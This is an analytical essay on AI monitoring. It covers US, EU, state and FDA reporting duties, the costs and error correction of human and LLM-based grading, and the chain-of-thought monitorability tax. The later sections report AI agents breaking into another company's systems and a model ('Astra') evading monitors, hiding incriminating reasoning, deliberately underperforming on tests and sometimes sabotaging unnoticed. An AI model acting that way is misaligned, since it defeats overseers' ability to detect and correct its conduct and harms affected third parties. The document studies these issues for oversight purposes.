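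Agencies also have to test before deployment, assess the likely impact, train staff, and give people a human review or appeal where appropriate. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the impact assessment. Small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these steps or safely stop using the system. OMB set no fines, and the memo creates no rights for the public.

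FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and found that some were not ready (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the monitoring protocols were unfinished and that no independent review had taken place. Five departments, including Justice, Homeland Security and Commerce (NIST's parent department), had posted no update.

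An agency can also avoid the duties by reclassifying a use. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at one of its laboratories as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant's output is rarely a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. Hiring is less clear. OMB's list includes pre-employment screening, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office advised in August that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact.

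OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) partly answers the workshop question about ordinary software. It lets agencies certify certain uses of off-the-shelf AI products together instead of reporting each one, but still requires them to report every high-impact use individually.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts the main duty to monitor on the "provider", the organisation that develops a system or commissions one, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The effort should be proportionate to the risk.

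Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have at most 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe, tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, and normally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

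The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments to the Act that took effect six days earlier gave organisations more time to prepare, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

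Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026, because the regulation describes the delay as covering three sections of the Act's third chapter, and these two articles are in the ninth. But a system counts as high-risk only under Article 6, which is in the postponed part, so the two articles have nothing to apply to until December 2027. The timetable for guidance fits this reading, since the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish advice on monitoring plans. The advice will include a voluntary template, whereas the original Act provided for a binding one.

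Systems put on the market before the new dates are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly. This suits a machine that stays the same for ten years, but if a chat assistant's supplier replaces the model every few months, the assistant's exemption will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

The amendments also strengthened enforcement against companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. These companies will generally report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act. The office can fine them for breaking any applicable provision, including provisions that were not in the Act's original list of offences, and can add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover.

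### The EU code for general-purpose models

The EU did not postpone its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching them since August 2026. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

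A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 turns this phrase into deadlines of two to 15 days. The deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is five days. Companies that sign the code also agree to monitor their models after release and, in most cases, to give independent evaluators free access to help.

Signing the code doesn't prove that a company complies with the law. As the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) points out, only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, give a company a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

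### Large developers in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly summarize for the state their assessments of the risk from using models internally.

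Every developer covered by SB 53 must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law doesn't specify how hard a developer must look for such deception. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, would not meet that part of the definition if nobody was hurt, but it could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code.

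New York's RAISE Act is similar but stricter on timing. Under the terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025, large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The federal government opposes many such state laws. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a single national framework. The order can't cancel a state law, because only Congress or a court can override one. Trump's plan for national legislation would also leave states free to regulate their own governments' use of AI, and those laws are the most likely to cover a county benefits office.

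### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long required reports on medical devices already in use, and the same rules apply to devices that contain AI. A manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

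These rules depend on someone noticing that the device was at fault. If an AI tool misses a tumour, the doctor may attribute the late diagnosis to the disease. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which suggests it had no settled method either.

However, the FDA can approve a threshold for a single product. A manufacturer that expects to update its AI can submit a plan describing the changes, the tests it will run and the results the new version must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting a new application each time.

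### The duties compared

| Rule | Who must act | What they must monitor | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-21 (practices due by 3 April 2026) | Federal agencies using high-impact AI | Performance, security, adverse effects, changes in system or setting | No incident report; agencies report waivers to OMB | 30 days for a waiver | No fine; the agency must stop the use |
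| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 (in practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems, with information from deployers | Performance and compliance over the system's lifetime | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
| EU general-purpose model rules and code (duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026) | Developers of models with systemic risk | Systemic risks | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
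| California SB 53 (from 1 January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic risk, under the large developers' own frameworks | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Severe risks, under their own safety protocols | Safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
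| FDA device reporting (in force) | Manufacturers and hospitals | Complaints and possible harm | Death, serious injury or, for manufacturers, a dangerous malfunction | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent; hospitals 10 working days | $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before inflation adjustments |

### What the benefits office would have to do

None of these rules requires the county office to monitor its assistant. The county isn't a federal agency, doesn't operate in the EU, hasn't trained a frontier model and doesn't make medical devices. The model's developer might have to report safety incidents to California or New York, but wrong appeal dates are far less serious than what either state counts as a safety incident.

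Older rules on benefits cover part of the problem. Federal rules on food support require states to check samples of cases for payment errors, and separate samples of refusals and terminations. If the assistant misleads a caseworker, these checks may find the resulting mistake. But a family that never applied because the assistant said they didn't qualify would be in neither sample.

If a federal agency ran the same assistant, it would have to consider M-25-21. The stronger reading is that the assistant is high-impact, because no caseworker ever sees the family that gave up, so the assistant's answer decided the outcome for that family. The agency might argue instead that the assistant only gives information and that caseworkers make the decisions. Under the stronger reading, the agency would have to test the assistant before launch, monitor it, give people a human review where appropriate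 and stop using it if it couldn't comply. The weekly list of 200 questions and a sample of live conversations would be a reasonable way to monitor it, but much less monitoring might also be reasonable.

The agency would also need to check whether it could delete the transcripts after ninety days. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether material from an AI system is a federal record depends on how the agency uses it, for example in making decisions. An agency can delete federal records only under an approved schedule, but some schedules let it delete short-lived records once it no longer needs them.

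In a European town, the assistant would probably be high-risk from December 2027 if its purpose was to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, but it might not be if it only explained the rules. NIST would call the town the deployer, but EU law could treat it as the provider if it had the assistant built and put it into service under its own name. The town would then need its own monitoring plan and have to report serious incidents itself. It would also normally have to keep logs for six months, so a rule to delete everything after ninety days would need another legal basis.

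### Breaches of terms of service

A model's terms of use usually forbid some uses, and Rao and colleagues describe tracking of breaches as minimal. One reason is that a breach can depend on facts outside the conversation. Suppose the supplier's terms bar the benefits office from refusing a claim without human review. The supplier can see that the assistant recommended a refusal, but not whether a caseworker checked it. The office knows whether a caseworker did, but it has little reason to report itself.

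Klyman, whom Rao and colleagues cite, also found little information on whether developers let users appeal. Without appeals, outsiders can't judge how accurate the enforcement is. Suppose a developer closes 500 accounts for misuse, 100 users appeal, and the developer restores 40 accounts. If those 40 decisions were correct, at least 8 per cent of the closures were mistakes, and the true share is probably higher because most users didn't appeal. If the developer publishes only the number of closures, outsiders can't tell whether its enforcement is strict or careless.

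EU law now gives developers a stronger reason to monitor for one kind of misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the amended AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers general systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material, if the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. The EU lists tools for detecting abuse among the possible measures.

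The regulation also accounts for how a provider releases its system. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can watch for attempts to get around its filters. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely more on what it does before release, such as removing abusive images from the training data, because it can't watch for such attempts.

### A complex policy landscape

Workshop attendees also complained of a "changing policy landscape". The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Biden and Trump administrations both issued major guidance on how agencies should govern their use of AI. The Trump administration's memo, M-25-21, replaced a Biden memo that was only about a year old, although it kept many of the same practices. Anyone who had prepared for the EU's original August 2026 deadline had to revise their plans in July 2026.

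A developer that operates in several places faces several reporting deadlines for the same event. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer determines that its model has contributed to a death, and that the event meets every definition of a reportable incident. The developer must report to New York by 4 March, under the EU code by 11 March, and to California by 16 March. If the danger is still imminent, California requires an alert by 2 March. If the model is part of a medical device, the device's manufacturer has until 31 March to report to the FDA.

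These deadlines are easy to track, but it is harder to decide whether an event meets each definition before anyone knows what happened. The shortest deadlines leave little time to find out. The EU eases this problem by letting providers send an incomplete first report. SB 53 allows California to accept reporting under a federal law that is at least as strict. A shared form for the basic facts would also help, even if the legal definitions still differed.

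### Standards that leave the threshold blank

The first shared challenge Rao and colleagues list is the lack of trusted standards. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one attendee said. Another asked whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on sale. Neither of the two well-known documents that seem like they should fill this gap specifies how many of an AI system's answers an organisation should check.

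NIST published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation monitors how its AI system behaves in production. Under "manage", it carries out a monitoring plan that includes ways to collect users' reports, override the system, respond to incidents and retire the system if necessary. But NIST deliberately let each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, because the same framework has to work for a hospital and a music app.

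ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, covers how organisations manage AI. Unlike NIST's framework, it lets outside auditors certify an organisation. The organisation must decide what to monitor, by which methods and how often, and keep evidence of the results. It must also carry out internal audits, which are a separate requirement from monitoring.

Suppose the benefits office decides in writing to check 20 answers a year and to act if fewer than half are correct. As calculated earlier, a sample that small couldn't reveal a fall in accuracy from 92 to 89 per cent. An auditor might well call the plan inadequate for advice about benefits, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum number to judge it against. A certificate therefore shows that an organisation has a process and follows it. A customer who wants to know whether the process would catch a fault has to ask for the sample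 size and the threshold.

The numbers are missing partly because thresholds depend heavily on the use and there is little evidence from live systems. Terms differ too. López-Dávila, quoted by Rao and colleagues, found that the ISO standards he assessed use "AI systems" in a different sense from the EU's AI Act.

European standards bodies have struggled to produce something more specific. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. The first harmonised standard, published in October 2026, covers AI providers' quality management systems. The rest are still in development.

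### Should rules come before methods?

The European delay is the best evidence for people who want lawmakers to wait. The EU set a deadline before the standards existed, so companies prepared without knowing exactly what would count as compliance. Lawmakers then postponed the deadline. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time. If she is right, the same problems will return in December 2027.

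Early rules can also lock in a bad measure. As Goodhart's law would predict, if a rule required 95 per cent accuracy on a standard list of questions, suppliers would train their models to answer that list. Attendees at NIST's workshops raised a related danger, the "streetlight effect", in which people measure what they have data on instead of what matters.

Supporters of binding rules argue that companies have too little incentive to monitor without them. One attendee said customers had no reason to pay extra for monitoring, and another complained that companies were not required to worry about harm to people. Delaying rules may not lead to better monitoring methods, because researchers need records from live systems to test new methods, and few organisations will keep and share such records unless they have to.

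The federal experience supports both sides. Veterans Affairs withdrew some uses, and Labor paused or ended those that fell short, so the deadline seems to have had an effect. But other agencies reclassified uses or missed it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told FedScoop it was "pretty concerning" that some agencies still struggled to report progress after working on such practices since March 2024. A lack of validated methods can't fully explain that, because an agency can publish an inventory or name an independent reviewer without them.

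Lawmakers could resolve much of the dispute by separating the duties that depend on a monitoring method from those that don't. An operator can keep logs, report a death and tell people how to appeal without new research. Setting a fixed accuracy level requires evidence about a particular use, so the FDA's approach of approving test criteria for each product is more promising than one accuracy level for all AI.

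For everything else, lawmakers could require operators to choose a threshold, publish it and report results against it. California already has a similar rule for catastrophic risk and can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. Under such a rule, the benefits office could still choose a threshold that was far too lax, but claimants, journalists and the county's elected board could see it and object.

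## What does monitoring cost, and can automated graders replace people?

Before the benefits office can publish results against a threshold, somebody has to grade the assistant's answers. Several people at NIST's workshops complained about the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring". Rao and colleagues don't give cost figures, staff numbers or an estimate of how many organisations monitor at all.

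### The price of human review

Suppose a national tax agency has a chat assistant that handles 2 million conversations a month, and staff read 1 per cent of them at three minutes each:

2,000,000 × 0.01 × 3 / 60 = 1,000 hours a month

A full-time reviewer works about 150 hours a month, so the agency needs between six and seven reviewers. At $40 an hour, the reading costs $480,000 a year, not counting the cost of training the reviewers, settling their disagreements or fixing the faults they find.

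The agency may not need to read that much. The sample needed to detect a given fall in accuracy hardly depends on traffic, so the agency could measure its overall accuracy as well as the county office does by reading 200 answers a week, which takes ten hours. But 200 answers are a tenth of the county's weekly questions and less than one in 2,000 of the agency's, so a small organisation spends far more staff time on monitoring per conversation. The larger sample would give the agency more detail, such as separate results for dozens of topics or groups of users.

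Monitoring requires qualified people as well as money. Attendees had trouble hiring experts and training existing employees. The county has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the caseworkers who know the rules well enough to mark answers are also needed to help waiting claimants. One attendee warned that an organisation with too few experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Engler, whom Rao and colleagues quote, thinks many federal agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms.

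Suppliers also release new features quickly, and before switching each one on, staff have to check that they can monitor it and that it complies with policy. Yampolskiy, also quoted in NIST AI 800-4, doubts that people can keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems, and this is the main reason automated graders are attractive.

### What an automated grader costs

An automated grader is a language model with instructions for marking answers. The office gives it a claimant's question, the assistant's answer and preferably the relevant benefit rule. The grader returns a pass or a fail for correctness, often with a short reason.

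An automated grader's cost depends mainly on how many tokens (words or parts of words) it reads and writes, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). If each conversation has 2,000 tokens and reading costs $1 per million tokens, the tax agency could have a grader read all 2 million conversations for $4,000 a month, a tenth of what it would pay people to read 1 per cent of them. Prices differ about tenfold between models. A grader that writes out its reasoning produces ten to a hundred times as much text, which raises the cost.

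AI agents are more expensive to monitor because a single task can take hundreds of steps. For a task with N steps of ℓ tokens each, the grader reads:

- Nℓ tokens if it checks once at the end
- ℓN(N + 1)/2 tokens if it rereads the whole record after every step

If an agent takes 200 steps of 500 tokens each, a grader that reads the full record once at the end reads 100,000 tokens, which costs 10 cents at $1 per million tokens. Rereading the record after every step takes about 10 million tokens and costs $10, but it can stop the agent before it deletes a file, while a check at the end can only detect the loss. A grader that reads only the latest steps is much cheaper but may miss harm that builds up over many of them.

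### How graders err

When a grader compares two answers, it may favour the one that comes first. An operator can test for this position bias by swapping the order. Graders also tend to favour longer answers, and some give higher marks to text that resembles their own. A grader and an assistant with similar training can also make the same mistake, such as using an outdated income limit, unless someone gives the grader the new rule.

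Grader errors unrelated to style also distort the total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that passes 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. A system that is right 60 per cent of the time would score 66, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time would score 84. The first score is too high and the second too low, so a 30-point difference shrinks to 18.

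A common measure of a grader's quality is Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers it passes plus the share of wrong answers it fails, minus 1. A perfect grader scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for two graders that marked two models' answers to difficult exam questions:

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
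|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Mistral Large graded Gemma 3's biology answers so poorly that its marks could have been guesses. Gemma 4 also graded those answers much less accurately than it graded Qwen's. A weakness shared by the Gemma models might explain part of that gap, but it can't explain all of it, because Mistral Large's gap was nearly as large.

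### Correcting the count

If the office knows how often its grader errs, it can correct the total with the formula it would use for rare harms. Suppose the grader catches 90 per cent of wrong answers, passes 95 per cent of good ones and reports that 8 per cent of answers are wrong. The true rate is:

(0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 per cent

In 10,000 conversations, that means 353 wrong answers. The grader flags 318 of them and also flags 482 good answers, for a total of 800. Without the correction, the office would think its assistant was wrong more than twice as often as it is.

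Caseworkers have to mark a sample themselves to learn the grader's error rates, so Lee and colleagues ask why the office shouldn't just use those human marks. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected count more precise than the human marks alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on an easier set of questions.

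The benefits office's grader would fail this test even though its J of 0.85 is higher than any in Fiedler's table. The figures below are for a case where caseworkers mark 2,000 random answers, which takes 100 hours, and the grader marks a very large number.

| How the office estimates the error rate | 95% margin around 3.5% |
|---|---|
| Human marks alone | ±0.8 points |
| Grader's total, corrected with the formula above | ±1.1 points |
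| Prediction-powered estimate, with the grader weighted for precision | ±0.7 points |

The formula does worse than the human marks because wrong answers are rare, so a small uncertainty about false alarms matters a lot. Prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the human result using the grader's marks, does a little better because it can give a weak grader less weight. It saves the caseworkers about a third of the marking.

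### When the correction fails

The correction works only while the grader's error rates stay the same, and an update to the assistant can change them. Suppose a new version writes longer, more cautious answers, and the grader starts to fail 7 per cent of good answers instead of 5. The assistant is no worse than before, but the grader now fails 9.9 per cent of all answers. The old correction turns that into an estimate that 5.8 per cent are bad, so the office would start looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

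The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the update doubles the true error rate to 7 per cent but makes the errors more plausible, so that the grader catches only 47 per cent of them, the grader will still report 8 per cent and the office's chart won't show the increase.

Using one set of error rates to compare two models is especially risky. In Fiedler's biology test, it gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In a simulation with a weak grader, the corrected comparison eventually became worse than one based on the raw marks, because dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch.

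A change in the assistant's accuracy alone causes less error. If the assistant's error rate rises to 10 per cent and the grader still marks right and wrong answers as it did before, the formula gives the right figure. Lee and colleagues show that a prediction-powered estimate based on old human marks does not. In this example, subtracting the grader's old average error would give 9 per cent. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs fresh human marks whenever accuracy may have changed, and both methods need them when the assistant, the grader or the marking instructions change.

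If the supplier updates the model every month and caseworkers mark 2,000 answers each time, the marking takes 1,200 hours a year, or eight months of one reviewer's time. The office could mark a few hundred answers after each update, and mark the full 2,000 only if the grader's error rates seem to have changed. But Fiedler cautions that finding no clear difference doesn't prove the rates are the same.

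### Combining people and graders

Graders are much better at finding failures than at counting them. If caseworkers read the 800 answers that the grader flagged, they find 318 real errors in 40 hours, compared with about 28 if they read 800 random answers. An office that wants to correct mistakes and write to the people affected can therefore find about eleven times as many errors per hour of reading by using the grader.

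These numbers suggest a reasonable answer to NIST's open question about combining automated and human checks, at least for a service like the benefits assistant. The grader should check every answer, and caseworkers should investigate the ones it flags. Caseworkers should also grade a random sample of all answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the office should base its published error rate on that sample. Without this sample, nobody would look at any of the 9,200 answers that the grader passes, about 35 of which are wrong.

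OpenAI similarly combines automated monitoring with people to watch its own agents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, from probes of a model's internal activity to an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The company also audits current traffic and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

### Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect

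A grader becomes less useful once people try to raise its marks. Suppose the supplier's contract pays a bonus when the grader passes 95 per cent of answers, and the grader tends to give higher marks to answers that cite a rule number. The supplier adjusts the assistant to cite one every time, even when it's the wrong rule. The grader's pass rate rises from 92 to 97 per cent, but the pass rate in the caseworkers' random sample doesn't change. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with the grader's pass rate as the target. A growing gap between the grader's marks and the caseworkers' would reveal the problem, provided that the bonus doesn't also depend on the caseworkers' sample.

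The streetlight effect can distort human marking too. Caseworkers can quickly mark an answer about an income limit, but they may argue for half an hour over whether a lodger counts as part of a household. If they skip the hard questions, the office will measure accuracy only on the easy ones. Suppose 30 per cent of questions are hard, and the assistant gets 80 per cent of those right and 97 per cent of the easy ones. Its real accuracy is about 92 per cent, but the office would report 97. The office would do better to mark fewer answers and allow time for the difficult ones.

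### Who pays for monitoring?

Suppose two suppliers offer the county the same assistant, but one charges $20,000 a year more because it monitors the answers. The county can easily compare the prices but not the number of faults it would avoid, so it will probably choose the cheaper one. The careful supplier then has to absorb the cost or drop the monitoring. The competitive pressure that attendees described can work this way even when nobody is reckless. The county could avoid this by requiring monitoring in its tender, so that every bidder includes it in the price.

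The attendee who complained about slow approvals said that administrative burden inside organisations delays hiring as well as field studies. If approval takes four months and the supplier updates the model every two, researchers will be studying a version that nobody had tested when they planned the work. An organisation could keep the review but avoid most of the delay by approving a standing protocol that also covers later versions, as long as the questions and privacy protections stay the same.

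### Do developers pay the monitorability tax?

In 2025, Baker and colleagues predicted a "monitorability tax", the performance or computing a developer gives up to keep a model's written reasoning readable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* tested this prediction that December. The company trained a family of models of different sizes and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the performance of a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing. Using that extra computing on the larger model would have given slightly better answers but less monitorable reasoning.

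OpenAI trained each model only once and tested capability on mathematics, science and programming, so the size of the tax in other subjects is uncertain. It also did not count the extra time users would have to wait. It concluded that developers may need to accept the tax as models improve.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra nine months later and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), monitors all external use of the model that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". That is spending on monitoring, but Baker and colleagues also had in mind what a developer gives up to keep the model itself monitorable. The overview reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform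 on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

OpenAI responds that these results come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Astra may behave better, but the drop in flags is weaker evidence of this because the model has also become harder to monitor.

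Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes a method that saves computing but leaves part of the model's reasoning out of the written text. OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the method in Astra to keep the reasoning legible. That choice may have made Astra less efficient, but the article doesn't say by how much. Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the method and taking it further.

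The tax will probably rise. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that stronger base models and some design changes let a model do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give a model more control over what it writes. They call these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

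Competition makes each developer less willing to accept the tax. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that a developer may not accept it unless it knows its rivals will too, and that regular disclosure could provide this assurance. They checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish against five indicators. No company reported all five, but each indicator was reported by at least one. One indicator is how much better a monitor performs when it can read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, which would show what a developer gains by accepting the tax.

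Disclosure alone may not be enough. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway, as Davies and Bearman acknowledge. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) had asked developers to consider monitorability in such decisions, for example by returning to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training. They accepted that a large gain in alignment might justify a small loss of monitorability, but that exception hardly applies to Astra, whose loss OpenAI itself called "substantial".

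### Can monitoring pay for itself?

Rao and colleagues argue that monitoring can speed up innovation and encourage adoption, because its findings improve the system and the pre-release tests. This is plausible, but they give no measurements of either effect.

By a rough calculation, whether monitoring saves the benefits office money depends on how much each wrong answer costs it. Marking 200 answers a week takes about $20,800 a year in caseworkers' time. Suppose that once a year a fault adds 60 wrong answers a week, and that monitoring detects it after about four weeks, while complaints alone would take six months to reveal it. Monitoring would then prevent about 1,300 wrong answers and pay for itself if each would have cost the office more than $16. A ten-minute phone call to correct a mistake costs less than $7, but an appeal that takes a caseworker three hours costs $120. The office would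 therefore save money if more than about one wrong answer in twelve led to an appeal and the rest to a phone call.

This counts only the office's own costs. If a family believes a wrong answer and never applies, it could lose thousands of dollars, but the office loses nothing and the government may save money. Monitoring can therefore be well worth the money for the public and still look like a loss in the office's budget.

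The summer's break-in at Hugging Face is a larger example of the same problem. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running at the time. OpenAI would have paid for that monitoring, but Hugging Face would have received much of the benefit.
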